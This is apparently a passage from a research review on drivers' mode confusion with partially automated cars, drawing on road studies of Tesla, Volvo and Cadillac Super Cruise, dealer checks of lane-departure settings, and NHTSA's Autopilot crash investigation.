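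The share of drivers who failed also cannot be read as a crash risk, because the researchers chose a bend that the system could not take and an obstacle that it would not avoid. In most real dropouts, the lane is straight enough or the driver alert enough that nothing happens. The comparisons between groups are more trustworthy, because manual and assisted drivers in Shen's experiment dealt with the same gust in the same simulator. But hardly any of these experiments recorded what drivers believed when the help ended. The researchers mostly asked later, after the car had left its lane or hit the obstacle and the drivers knew that the system would not save them.

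## Observed drives on public roads

When a researcher rides along on an ordinary road, drivers' words and hand positions during the drive show whether they believe the car is steering. Several teams have filmed such drives without staging any failures. Drivers inadvertently turned off the steering assistance themselves, usually by moving the wrong lever, turning the wheel slightly or pressing a pedal. Some then kept their hands off the wheel even though the car was no longer steering.

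### Six months in one car

In 2017 the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published a record of her six months with a Tesla Model S. According to van der Ploeg and colleagues, her most frequent problem was mode confusion. The lever for cruise control and Autosteer sat directly below the turn signal lever. Several times she meant to change lanes, but the car sped up instead and she had to intervene.

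Norman would have called this a slip, because the driver knew what she wanted to do but moved the wrong lever. It then became a mode problem, because the car was following a new command while she thought she had only switched on a turn signal. She soon noticed the mistake because the car accelerated. If the wrong lever had switched Autosteer on or off on a straight road, she would have had fewer cues.

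Endsley knew far more than most owners about how people lose track of automation, but that did not prevent her from making mistakes. She was looking for them, so she probably recorded more than an ordinary owner would remember. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, cite her record as evidence that such mistakes can persist in experienced drivers. They suspect that Tesla's software updates were partly responsible, because the updates kept subtly changing how the system worked. Her record necessarily omits any confusion she never discovered.

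### "I had a handle on it"

Banks and colleagues had 12 people each drive a Tesla Model S for about 40 minutes on public roads in Warwickshire, England, including two motorways. The drivers were 20 to 49 years old, and all had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance before. The researchers briefly explained Autopilot's controls and icons but gave no further training, because buyers received none either. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat. Cameras filmed the road, the cabin, the control lever and the instrument panel so the team could compare what drivers said with what the car was doing. They counted a mode confusion when a driver said the system was in one mode but it was in another.

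They counted five, in four of the 12 drivers. In every case, the driver thought that Autopilot was on when it was off.

One driver wanted to find out whether Autopilot would leave the motorway by itself. The driver signaled, asked "will it do it?" and held both hands just off the wheel, ready to grab it. The driver then accidentally nudged the wheel, which switched Autopilot off. The driver didn't notice and kept both hands off the wheel, so nobody was steering for a short time. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and told the safety driver, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

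This driver was watching the road and had prepared to take over. The test could not reveal that Autopilot was off, because the car would also have carried straight on if Autopilot had been on but unable to take the exit. The driver had no reason to doubt that Autopilot was on and had failed to take the exit, and probably formed a false belief about what it does at exits.

Another driver moved the control lever to engage Autopilot and let go of the wheel, although the instrument panel showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver looked more closely at the panel, noticed the problem, and took the wheel again. Janssen and colleagues later described the same kind of mistake, using the example of a lever pull that fails to register.

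Banks and colleagues also describe an episode as mode confusion in which Autopilot was working. The driver let go of the wheel as soon as it engaged and looked around outside. After 60 seconds, a message on the panel told the driver to put hands on the wheel, but the driver didn't see it. A tone sounded 15 seconds later, and the driver looked confused but did nothing. The safety driver had to explain the alerts, and the driver took the wheel after 77 seconds without touching it. This driver was right that Autopilot was on, but didn't know that it now required a response. The episode differs from the five in which drivers believed Autopilot was on when it was off, so it is unclear whether the team counted it.

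The driver in that episode had been looking out of the car, which is what a supervising driver should mostly do. Banks and colleagues see a paradox here. Autopilot may free drivers to watch their surroundings more closely, but they then glance less often at the panel that shows whether Autopilot is on.

Eleven of the 12 drivers kept their hands off the wheel long enough to trigger the message about holding it. The message appeared 20 times in all, and seven of those warnings escalated to the tone. Banks and colleagues put the total hands-off time at 21.75 minutes, which is exactly 20 periods of 60 seconds plus seven of 15 seconds. The true total must be higher, because this figure leaves out every period under 60 seconds and any seconds that drivers took to respond. A driver who let go for 40 seconds at a time would not be counted, but would be just as exposed if the steering stopped.

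### Noticing by feel

Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion*, observed 21 drivers using partial automation in normal highway traffic. The car was again a Tesla Model S. Many drivers switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Some of them then believed the car was still steering and controlling its speed when it was only controlling its speed or doing neither.

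These drivers seldom learned from the dashboard whether the car was steering. Often the researchers told them, or the car did something unexpected. One 51-year-old man had his foot off the accelerator and his hands on the wheel, so he could feel that he was having to keep the car in its lane himself. "I realized that it wasn't steering itself," he told the researchers. He noticed that the large blue Autopilot icon was missing only after he realized this. Speed control was on and steering was off, the state described in the earlier table of events.

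Other drivers in the same experiment realized that they were driving manually when the car didn't slow down as they expected, according to Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*. Drivers get this clue only if cruise control has ended too, and they get it at a bad moment, while waiting for the car to brake. At least one accidental disengagement went unnoticed even though the car had sounded an alert.

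Wilson and colleagues attribute the confusion to weak cues about mode changes and the current mode. They found that drivers trusted the technology more after the drive than before it, and felt safer. Drivers also reported being less engaged than in manual driving. The confusion apparently did not discourage most of them, perhaps because, as van der Ploeg and colleagues note, it never led to a dangerous situation.

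Passengers might help, since they have time to look at the dashboard. In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) recorded the conversations of groups of two or three people riding in a Tesla Model X on the roads of the US Air Force Academy. Each group drove a 12.8-mile loop three times. Beforehand, the driver watched a training video, practiced switching the features on and off, and took a quiz, repeating the training after any wrong answer. This was far more preparation than Banks's drivers had.

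At least one driver lost track of whether Autopilot was on. When the experimenter asked this driver to turn it back on, the driver answered, "it's not on? I thought it was on." The front passenger asked whether Autopilot had been steering through the winding stretch they had just driven. The driver said no, and thought that they had turned it off themselves. So the driver had switched Autopilot off on purpose, or at least half remembered doing so, but later believed it was on. None of the designs discussed so far rules out this error, including Tesla's, in which drivers should be able to rely on memory to know whether Autopilot is on.

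In other exchanges, passengers were unsure whether the driver or the car had acted. One front passenger asked after a bend, "Was that turn all the car?" In another car, a passenger heard a beep when a deer appeared but could not tell from the sound whether the driver had braked or the car had detected the deer.

Momen and colleagues think passengers contributed to mode confusion by distracting the driver. That is plausible, but they didn't observe anyone driving alone for comparison. Eight of the 18 groups whose conversations they analyzed talked about problems with the automation. That category also included boredom and awkward handovers, so the share of groups with mode confusion is unknown. A driver in another group expected Autopilot to stop for a deer, waited, and braked or steered at the last moment when it didn't. That driver knew which mode the car was in but misjudged what the system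 would do, much like the test-track drivers who waited for their Volvo to avoid a garbage bag.

### Three modes in one Volvo

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson studied how drivers cope with a car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 automation. Few such cars were on sale, so they simulated Level 3 using the *Wizard of Oz* method. Sixteen people drove a modified Volvo XC90 on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, for about 45 minutes. Level 2 was Volvo's Pilot Assist. When participants switched on "Level 3," a hidden driver in the back seat took over the car, while a second person in the back controlled the dashboard display. All the participants regularly used cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained both systems to them before the drive.

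Three drivers accidentally switched Level 2 off a total of six times by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator for too long. They eventually saw from the dashboard that the system was off but couldn't work out why. One correctly guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Another said, "Disengaged. Something again." The problem recurred for all three because the display showed that the system was off but not why, and none of them connected the change with their use of the pedals.

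Kim and colleagues consider these drivers confused because they either missed the change or could not explain it. By the narrower definition, a driver is mode-confused only until they see that Level 2 is off. After that, the driver knows the mode but has a faulty mental model, like the Tesla owners whose cars returned control to them for no reason they could find. Each problem makes the other worse. For example, a driver who doesn't know that braking turns off the steering assistance has no reason to check the dashboard after braking.

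Another three drivers were unsure which mode they were in when Level 3 ended, all at the first request to take over. Two of them had been using Level 2 before they switched to Level 3 and expected the car to return to Level 2, but it went to manual driving. Nearly all respondents to Kim's earlier survey expected manual driving after such a request, so most people would probably have guessed right. A wrong guess is dangerous, though, because the driver expects steering help that has stopped.

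Five drivers also took their hands off the wheel during Level 2, 11 times in all, although the researchers had told them not to. In two cases their hands hovered near the wheel, as if they were testing the car. In the other nine they simply let go. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have misunderstood the instructions, mistaken Level 2 for Level 3, or kept letting go out of habit from Level 3 despite knowing better. The video does not show whether a driver was mistaken or careless, a problem Boos and colleagues had tried to solve with interviews.

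Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) analyzed the drives again in *Mind Over Matter*, tracing each error to a misconception. They matched the video with what the driver was saying at that moment and with a half-hour interview afterward. They counted 25 mode confusions in eight of the 16 drivers and attributed 24 of them to drivers not understanding how the purposes of Level 2 and Level 3 differed. One driver let go of the wheel at Level 2 and complained, "it's not clear when it wants to help me." Others kept their hands on the wheel and watched the road at Level 3, when they no longer had to.

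Holding the wheel unnecessarily is harmless, and a driver may do it out of distrust rather than confusion. Counting it is therefore more useful for studying whether people understand the levels than for measuring danger. Novakazi and colleagues also had to assign each error to a single main cause, although they acknowledge that the causes overlap in a driver's mind.

### What five drives taught

Nearly all the drivers observed were new to the car they drove. Sullivan and Flannagan (2019), in *Understanding Lane-Keeping Assist*, followed 31 drivers in Michigan through five weekly drives of about an hour and a half each (a 32nd dropped out after three). Half were aged 20 to 50 and half 60 to 70. Each driver used the same car throughout, either a compact sedan with lane centering or a larger, more expensive car with lane departure prevention. Both cars also had adaptive cruise control. The drivers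 read excerpts from the owner's manual, and experimenters rode in the back but explained nothing about the systems. After each drive, the drivers rated how well each system suited various conditions on a five-point scale.

Drivers rated lane centering 1.2 points higher than lane departure prevention for suitability on winding roads. They were partly right, since only lane centering follows a curve. But lane centering often fails on curves, as the BMW's did in IIHS's tests. The drivers' ratings for curves did not change clearly over the five weeks.

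The drivers of the car with lane centering also rated it better at handling potholes and objects in the road, which neither steering system responds to. They rated its cruise control about one point more suitable for winding roads, although the two cruise controls were similar. Sullivan and Flannagan suggest that a driver who constantly feels the steering system working comes to think more highly of the whole car. The two cars also differed in size and price, but price is an unlikely explanation because the cheaper car got the better ratings.

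This complicates the earlier calculation about silence, which favored systems that drivers feel often. Frequent tugs help drivers notice when the steering stops, but they may also lead drivers to overestimate the system, which may leave them less ready when it stops.

The drivers learned some of the systems' limits through experience. With each drive, they rated lane-keeping assistance about 0.15 points less suitable for construction zones, a total fall of about 0.6 points by the fifth drive. Their ratings for potholes, objects, pedestrians and cyclists also fell. But their belief that adaptive cruise control detects vehicles of all sizes stayed at about 4.5 out of 5, contrary to the manuals. Drivers seem to correct a belief when they experience something that contradicts it, and on a highway they rarely encounter a small vehicle that the radar misses. Sullivan and Flannagan also asked the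 drivers about confusion over the system's state but did not publish the answers with these results.

### What the driver did to end the help

The causes differ from car to car.

| Study | Car | What led to the wrong belief | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Tesla Model S | Moved the cruise lever instead of the turn signal | The car sped up |
| Banks and colleagues | Tesla Model S | Turned the wheel slightly, failed to engage Autopilot, or misread the display | A closer look at the display in one case; one driver never found out |
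| Wilson and colleagues | Tesla Model S | Had trouble with the physical controls | Researchers, or the car's behavior |
| Momen and colleagues | Tesla Model X | Switched Autopilot off and lost track | The experimenter's request |
| Kim and colleagues | Volvo XC90 | Pressed the brake or held the accelerator down | The dashboard, after some time |

Drivers tended to switch the system off by accident, through whichever input their car treated as a command to stop. In a Tesla, a slight turn of the wheel cancels Autosteer, and drivers in Banks's study did this without noticing. Volvo's Level 2 system ended when the driver braked or held the accelerator down, as drivers in Kim's study did. Mueller and colleagues found that the Ford and Nissan systems tolerated small steering corrections, so a driver who nudged the wheel with hovering hands would probably have kept the assistance, though they could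 still lose it in other ways.

Some of these causes are specific to certain generations of controls. The current Tesla Model Y engages Autosteer with one button press instead of two lever pulls, so failed engagements may have become rarer. Drivers can still cancel Autosteer accidentally or forget that they switched it off.

In nearly all the published cases, drivers believed that the car was helping when it wasn't. These cases may predominate partly because the mistake is easier to see. Video clearly shows hands leaving the wheel of a car in manual mode. A driver who keeps steering without realizing that lane centering is also steering looks like any other careful driver, so researchers would notice the mistake only if the driver said something that revealed it.

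Researchers disagree on whether experience removes mode confusion. Kim and colleagues expect accidental deactivations to become rarer with use, and note that Wilson's drivers made theirs early in the drive. They also warn that drivers who never learn the cause may keep repeating the error, as three of their own drivers did. Over six months, Endsley still recorded mode confusion as her most frequent problem. Practice might not prevent her slips, which came from two levers that were easy to mix up, whereas a driver who learns that the brake ends the assistance can remember it.

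### Five confusions in eight hours

Banks's 12 drivers spent about 40 minutes each in the car, or eight hours altogether. Five confusions in that time is a crude rate of about 0.6 per hour.

Chance alone makes the hourly rate very uncertain, because it is based on only five events. If confusions occur independently and at a steady rate, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 per hour. Four of the 12 drivers (a third) were affected, but the true share among similar drivers could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%.

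The definition matters as much as the sample. The three figures below include two from the same 16 drives in the Volvo:

| What the researchers counted | Events | Hours of driving | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver says the system is in the wrong mode (Banks and colleagues) | 5 | About 8 | About 0.6 |
| Driver switches Level 2 off by accident (Kim and colleagues) | 6 | About 12 | About 0.5 |
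| Driver seems unsure of the mode or mixes up the levels (Novakazi and colleagues) | 25 | About 12 | About 2.1 |

The agreement between the first two rows is a coincidence, since one counts beliefs and the other counts actions. The hours are also a poor basis for comparison because they include time when the driver was steering manually on purpose and, in the Volvo, up to 16 minutes per driver at Level 3, when nobody could switch off Level 2 by accident. Leaving out the Level 3 minutes raises Kim's figure to about 0.8 per hour.

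Several features of Banks's drives probably pushed the rate up. The recordings came from an experiment on handing over control, in which the researchers repeatedly prompted drivers to switch Autopilot on and off. Each switch is a chance to misjudge the mode, and a commuter who turns the system on once and leaves it on for half an hour switches far less often. A rate per switch would be easier to apply to other drives, but Banks and colleagues did not report one. The drivers were also new to the car, and two of them were deliberately testing its limits.

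Other features of the study lowered the count of confusions. The researchers could identify a confusion only if the driver said something that revealed it, so they would have missed a driver who was silently wrong for 20 seconds and then happened to take the wheel. People may also behave better with a safety driver beside them, and the safety driver was there to help them keep track of the display, which commuters have to do alone.

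A count of events also does not show how long each one lasted. A driver who lets go of the wheel and looks down at the panel a second later adds one event to the count, and so does a driver who relies on Autopilot for a minute after switching it off. The probability in Janssen and colleagues' model depends on the total time spent in the wrong belief. None of these teams published that time, and it would be hard to measure, because a researcher who notices a driver's hands hovering over the wheel of a car in manual mode has a duty to speak up, which ends the confusion.

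Researchers are still working out how to measure mode confusion. Van der Ploeg and colleagues point out that a late or odd reaction could also come from distraction or a heavy workload, so no single measure isolates mode confusion. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management commissioned a measurement method because little of the approval process for new cars concerns how well drivers and systems interact. De Goede, Cleij and colleagues took on the task in *Who is driving?* (2025), aiming for a proof of concept.

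## Everyday use: how often the systems are on

The drivers in Banks's study switched Autopilot on and off because researchers asked them to. In ordinary driving, the number of chances to misjudge a system depends on how often drivers have it on and how often it starts and stops. Checks at car dealers show how often drivers have lane departure systems on. For partial automation, researchers have used data sent from customers' cars and video from borrowed ones.

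### Lane departure systems in the service bay

IIHS checks the settings of cars that owners bring to dealers for service. Its first check, of Hondas, found lane departure warning on in only a third of the cars and forward collision warning on in all but one, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*. A 2016 check of nine makes found lane departure warning or prevention on in 51% of cars. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) found that the share had risen to 87% among 2,384 cars at ten dealerships around Washington, D.C., between August and October 2023.

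The mix of makes explains part of the rise. Mazda and Volvo owners mostly leave the system on, and each make accounted for about a third of the 2023 sample. But the share with lane departure prevention on also rose among Fords and Hondas. Almost every car in 2023 could steer or brake itself back into the lane, and most warned by vibrating the steering wheel. Hyundai and Kia, which still relied mainly on sounds, had the highest shares of cars with the system switched off. Systems that drivers control through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a single button.

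IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* concludes that carmakers have largely solved the problem of annoying alerts. However, the share of systems switched on ranged from 56% to 99% across makes, which suggests that some carmakers had not solved it.

A system counted as "on" may warn the driver without steering. In 2023, 76% of cars that could both warn and steer were set to correct a drift, and 11% were set only to warn. Among Fords, 42% were set only to warn and 35% to correct. A driver who has forgotten the setting, or who bought the car used and never checked it, may wait for a correction that won't come. Vibration in the wheel does little to help the driver identify the setting, because many cars that correct a drift vibrate too.

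The check covered only systems that keep their last setting when the car restarts, so it can't show what happens under a rule like Europe's, which requires the function to turn back on at every start. Similarly, some Mazdas in the sample had a button that turned off several assistance functions only until the next start, while the menu setting stayed the same between starts. All 254 of these Mazdas had the lane system on in the menu, but the observers could not tell how often drivers pressed the button on the road.

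Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning Systems*, used data sent from 1,958 General Motors cars from model year 2013 over about a year. The cars gave warnings but did not steer. In the Chevrolet Equinox, which could only beep, lane departure warning was off 71% of the time. In Cadillacs set to vibrate the seat, it was off 38% of the time. Drivers switched it off more and more until the car had covered about 10,000 miles, then kept to one setting.

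Those rates are from an older generation of cars, but the study also measured how often the system was able to work. Above its minimum speed of 35 mph, the median car's system was ready about 80% of the time. When it wasn't ready, this was mostly because the camera could not reliably detect the lane lines. Bad weather and poor visibility accounted for far less than 1% of driving time. In Cadillacs with seat vibration, the warning was switched on 62% of the time and ready for about 80% of that, so it could have warned the driver during roughly half of the driving above 35 mph.

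When the system was on, it warned the median driver 37 times per 100 miles. At the cars' average speed of about 31 mph, that is roughly 11 warnings an hour, compared with the two steering corrections an hour assumed in the earlier calculation about silence. A driver who is 90% sure that the system is on, and who drives as usual without feeling a warning, should be only 50% sure after about 12 minutes instead of 66, provided they notice the absence. Warnings probably also come in clusters, such as when a driver changes lanes repeatedly without signaling, which makes a quiet spell less informative.

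### Freeway driving with Super Cruise

Partial automation works only when drivers turn it on, so researchers have to record trips to learn how much drivers use it. The largest set of records comes from a University of Michigan team working with General Motors. *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, covers 2,642 Cadillac CT6 sedans over 14 months, from February 2020 into April 2021. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped freeways and some other divided highways, while a camera checked that they were looking ahead.

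The cars traveled about 24 million miles, 1.7 million (7%) of them with Super Cruise engaged. The share was 18% on freeways and 45% when every condition for engaging was met. Use varied widely between cars. Of those that had driven at least 100 miles and been on a freeway, 28% never used Super Cruise, while 14% of the rest had it engaged for more than half of their freeway distance.

Drivers mostly chose easy conditions:

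| Condition on a stretch of freeway | Odds of engaging Super Cruise, compared with the alternative |
|---|---|
| Daytime rather than night | 0.76 |
| Heavy rain rather than none | 0.75 |
| Urban rather than non-urban | 0.81 |
| Free-flowing traffic throughout rather than not at all | 2.57 |
| Congestion throughout rather than not at all | 0.38 |

Drivers used lane centering less on curves. Avoiding difficult roads keeps them away from many of the places where it fails. But on a straight, quiet freeway, drivers take longest to feel that the system has stopped steering.

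These figures reveal little about use on other roads, because Super Cruise was not available on most of them. The data also cover a single luxury model during the first year of the pandemic, when traffic was often unusually light. Hands-free systems have since spread to more cars and roads, so current owners may use them differently.

### Who hands over, and how often

The average engagement lasted 5.1 minutes and the median 2.6 minutes. Only 15% lasted longer than 9.4 minutes. When drivers turned the system back on during the same trip, the median gap was 49 seconds. Drivers of these cars therefore rarely turned the assistance on once and left it on for half an hour.

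In 57% of engagements, drivers overrode Super Cruise at least once by steering for themselves, for example to change lanes. An override pauses the system's steering without disengaging it, so it does not count as a cancellation. Most of these overrides lasted less than ten seconds. When an engagement ended, the car often issued a takeover request, a flashing red light on the wheel that signaled the driver to steer.

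LeBlanc and colleagues report one takeover request per 8.8 minutes of use and break down the causes. Combining those shares with the 304,376 engagements in 25,489 hours gives approximate rates:

| Event | Who starts it | Per hour of use | Per 100 miles of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Driver | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| Engagement with at least one override | Driver | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| End without a takeover request | Mostly driver | 5.1 | 7.6 |
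| Takeover request at a system limit or fault | System | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Takeover request after an attention reminder | System, because of the driver | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Takeover request during an override | Driver | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Takeover request after the driver disengages without steering | Driver | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Each engagement passes the steering to the car and eventually back to the driver, so the steering switches between them about 24 times per hour of use. If the car resumed steering after most of the overrides, the total is above 30, or about one switch every two minutes. The average car in this fleet had Super Cruise engaged for less than a fifth of its freeway distance, so an hour of its freeway driving would include about two engagements.

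About a third of the engagements ended because the system reached a limit or detected a fault. Some of these endings were expected, because Super Cruise also reaches a limit when the driver takes an exit, and a driver leaving the freeway expects to steer. Sudden dropouts are more worrying, but LeBlanc and colleagues could not separate them from the expected endings.

After takeover requests away from exits, hard braking was more common than expected from the cars' gentler braking, based on matched drives without Super Cruise. Startled drivers may have braked hard as they took in the traffic around them, but the data did not show whether the driver or the car had braked. Across all driving on matched stretches of road, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise than without it.

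AAA recorded about one dropout every 69 miles in hands-free 2024 models. That rate excludes requests to put hands back on the wheel, and it comes from heavy traffic, which Super Cruise owners tended to avoid. Comparing the two rates therefore cannot show whether newer cars return control to the driver less often.

If a driver did not take over promptly, Super Cruise could lock itself out until the car was next started, even after the driver responded. This happened at least once in 32% of the cars whose drivers used it. Six times, a car stopped in its lane because it detected no takeover, and in two of those cases it had been traveling at over 60 mph in the preceding minute. The records don't show whether the drivers were asleep, were testing the car, or had steered without the car registering it.

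### Four weeks in a Volvo

Drivers may also change how they use a system as they get to know it. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent people Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel, and filmed them for four weeks. The drivers became 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes Ian Reagan, who led the study, as saying that drivers used to Pilot Assist were "more than 12 times as likely" to take their hands off the wheel with it on as when driving manually. The change over time was smaller. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, which included handling electronics as well as letting go of the wheel. The abstract of *Disengagement from driving when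 using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) confirms that the hands-off comparison was with manual driving, and that the trial had only ten drivers.

IIHS and MIT later added 19 drivers. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) analyzed the original ten drivers again as group A, along with two new groups, and compared the first two weeks with the last two. They included only driving above 25 mph on limited-access roads such as freeways.

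| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Hands off in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In group A's last two weeks, drivers had both hands off the wheel about ten times as much with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. Using a statistical model, Reagan and colleagues estimated that the odds were about 17 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 88. The interval is wide because there was little hands-off driving to measure, 6.2% of one hour, or less than four minutes, across ten drivers.

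Group B never developed the habit, and its drivers held the wheel almost constantly. In the last two weeks, though, they spent 24% of their few Pilot Assist minutes on tasks such as eating and grooming, up from 1% at first. Group C drove hands-free more with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving from the start, and this changed little over the trial. With Pilot Assist on, its drivers were also eating, using a phone or handling the controls about a third of the time in both halves of the trial, about twice as much as in manual driving.

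So more than one pattern of adaptation is possible, and the 12-fold figure describes only one group of ten drivers. Volvo also changed the car between groups. After the first software update, Pilot Assist kept steering in places where it had previously become inactive. The second update made the hands-on-wheel warning more urgent. Volvo said the updates also let drivers steer more before lane centering became inactive. Researchers also explained the system's limits to groups A and B but emphasized its benefits to group C. With this many differences between the groups, the trial can't show which one mattered.

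All three groups used Pilot Assist for fewer hours in the second half of the month. They also drove less, but Pilot Assist's share of the recorded hours still fell, from about 28% to 16%. Some drivers may have tried it out of curiosity and then decided against it. Those who kept using it had more practice, and in groups A and B they paid less attention to the wheel or the road. Four weeks is still a short time, given that General Motors owners took 10,000 miles to settle on a lane departure warning setting. Reagan and colleagues note that MIT's recordings of Tesla owners driving their own cars showed much more hands-free driving than the recordings from these Volvos.

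### Hands off while nothing steers

Drivers who let go of the wheel while Pilot Assist was steering may have known which mode the car was in. In principle, researchers could look for drivers who let go while the car was not steering by comparing the state shown on the instrument panel with the position of the driver's hands.

In the Volvo trial, Pilot Assist was on but temporarily inactive for 0.7% of the total driving time, about one hour. A driver could most easily misjudge who is steering in this standby state. Reagan and colleagues removed this hour from the analysis because it was so short and because either the driver or the system could have caused the pause.

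The hour amounts to about 3% of the time that Pilot Assist was switched on. If drivers let go as often in standby as group A did late in the trial with the steering active, they would have their hands off the wheel in standby for about 0.2% of that time, or roughly seven seconds per hour. This is only an illustration. The true figure could be lower because drivers who notice that the steering has paused will take the wheel, or higher because letting go may be what made the system pause.

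The trial did keep data from when drivers used adaptive cruise control alone, which controls the car's speed but not its steering. In their first two weeks, group A's drivers had both hands off the wheel 0.6% of the time with adaptive cruise control alone, about as often as with Pilot Assist, compared with 0.3% in manual driving. The odds of having both hands off were 2.35 times as high as in manual driving, a statistically significant difference. This pattern would fit new drivers who thought that Pilot Assist was on, but it would also fit drivers who knew that they had to steer and relaxed because the car was handling its speed. It also rests on about one minute of video.

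Hands-off driving is not always a sign of mode confusion. One driver in Group C repeatedly steered with a leg, keeping their hands off the wheel for more than 20 seconds at over 55 mph with lane centering off. This looked like the clearest case of mode confusion in the trial until the researchers examined the video more closely. This driver accounted for 87% of the group's hands-off time with adaptive cruise control in the last two weeks.

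The Super Cruise records also contain a less obvious sign of the same problem. About 4% of the takeover requests that LeBlanc and colleagues sorted by cause came after the driver had ended the assistance, for instance by braking, without taking hold of the steering wheel. That is about 5,500 of roughly 137,500 requests, or one for every three hours and 40 minutes of use. A driver who believes that the car keeps steering after they brake, as up to 23% of the respondents in Kim's survey did, would cause this kind of request.

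Most of these drivers were probably just slow to move their hands. They took the wheel about 1.75 seconds after the request on average, compared with about 2.8 seconds when the system had reached a limit, which suggests that many were already reaching for it. The comparison is more reliable than either time, because the cars reported their state only once a second and every request lasted at least a second by design. The data can't distinguish a driver who was slow from one who misjudged whether the system was steering, and General Motors collected no video from these cars that might have helped.

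Super Cruise drivers also got a warning that many other drivers don't get. When the car detected that nobody had taken the steering wheel, it flashed a red light on the wheel within moments. In a car with a small icon and no sound, the drivers in those 5,500 cases would have had to notice for themselves that they needed to steer.

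## Crash investigations and crash rates

Most drivers who misjudge whether the car is steering realize it in time. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators count 111 crashes in which the driver may not have noticed in time. In each, the driver seems to have canceled a Tesla's Autosteer by moving the wheel while cruise control kept the car at speed, and the car then left its lane or the road.

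The count comes from investigation EA22-002, which grew out of a smaller inquiry into Teslas that hit emergency vehicles. EA22-002 covered Autopilot, Tesla's name for Autosteer and adaptive cruise control working together.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes from early 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. For the 446 earlier crashes, they studied video, data logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed, braking and other readings around a crash. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions and had video and logs for only some.

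| Category | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering canceled Autosteer but not cruise control | 111 | 0 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little data to decide | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully engaged | 81 | 7 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta | 75 | 1 |
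| Other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, bases its findings on 467 crashes. Autopilot's steering had been canceled in 24% of them.

Investigators had detailed records for 55 of the 111 cancellation crashes. In some, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, smaller, intermittent steering inputs changed the car's heading until it ran off the road. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 meters in five seconds. The 55 crashes injured one person.

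Mode confusion would explain these crashes well. With Autosteer off and cruise control on, the car feels much as it did with Autosteer on, and a driver who knew that the steering had stopped would presumably have steered. But a driver who had fallen asleep against the wheel or was reaching for something on the floor would leave a similar record without having any belief about the mode. NHTSA wrote in its crash analysis that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly" switched Autosteer off, and named driver disengagement, coupled with Autopilot's design, as the main contributor. The agency's closing summary leaves out the "may." Because NHTSA did not report what any of these drivers believed, the 111 crashes are best described as consistent with mode confusion.

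The 81 cases in the table that were unrelated or lacked full Autopilot engagement may also include some confused drivers. A driver who pulled the lever once instead of twice, as in Janssen and colleagues' example, would have had cruise control without steering. If that driver crashed and told the police that Autopilot was on, the case would probably belong in this group. NHTSA did not say how many of the 81 involved such a mistake.

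All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal, and drivers in the frontal crashes were generally right that Autopilot was on. Investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view in 109 of the 211 frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Across 135 incidents with usable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a highway, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided it. Drivers who braked late or not at all resemble those on the Swedish test track who watched a garbage bag approach and waited for the Volvo to act, except that many of the Tesla drivers were probably not watching. Drivers who knew Autopilot was on were not mode-confused by the narrow definition, but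 an unknown share of the 211 would count under the wide one, which includes drivers who misunderstand their duty to supervise.

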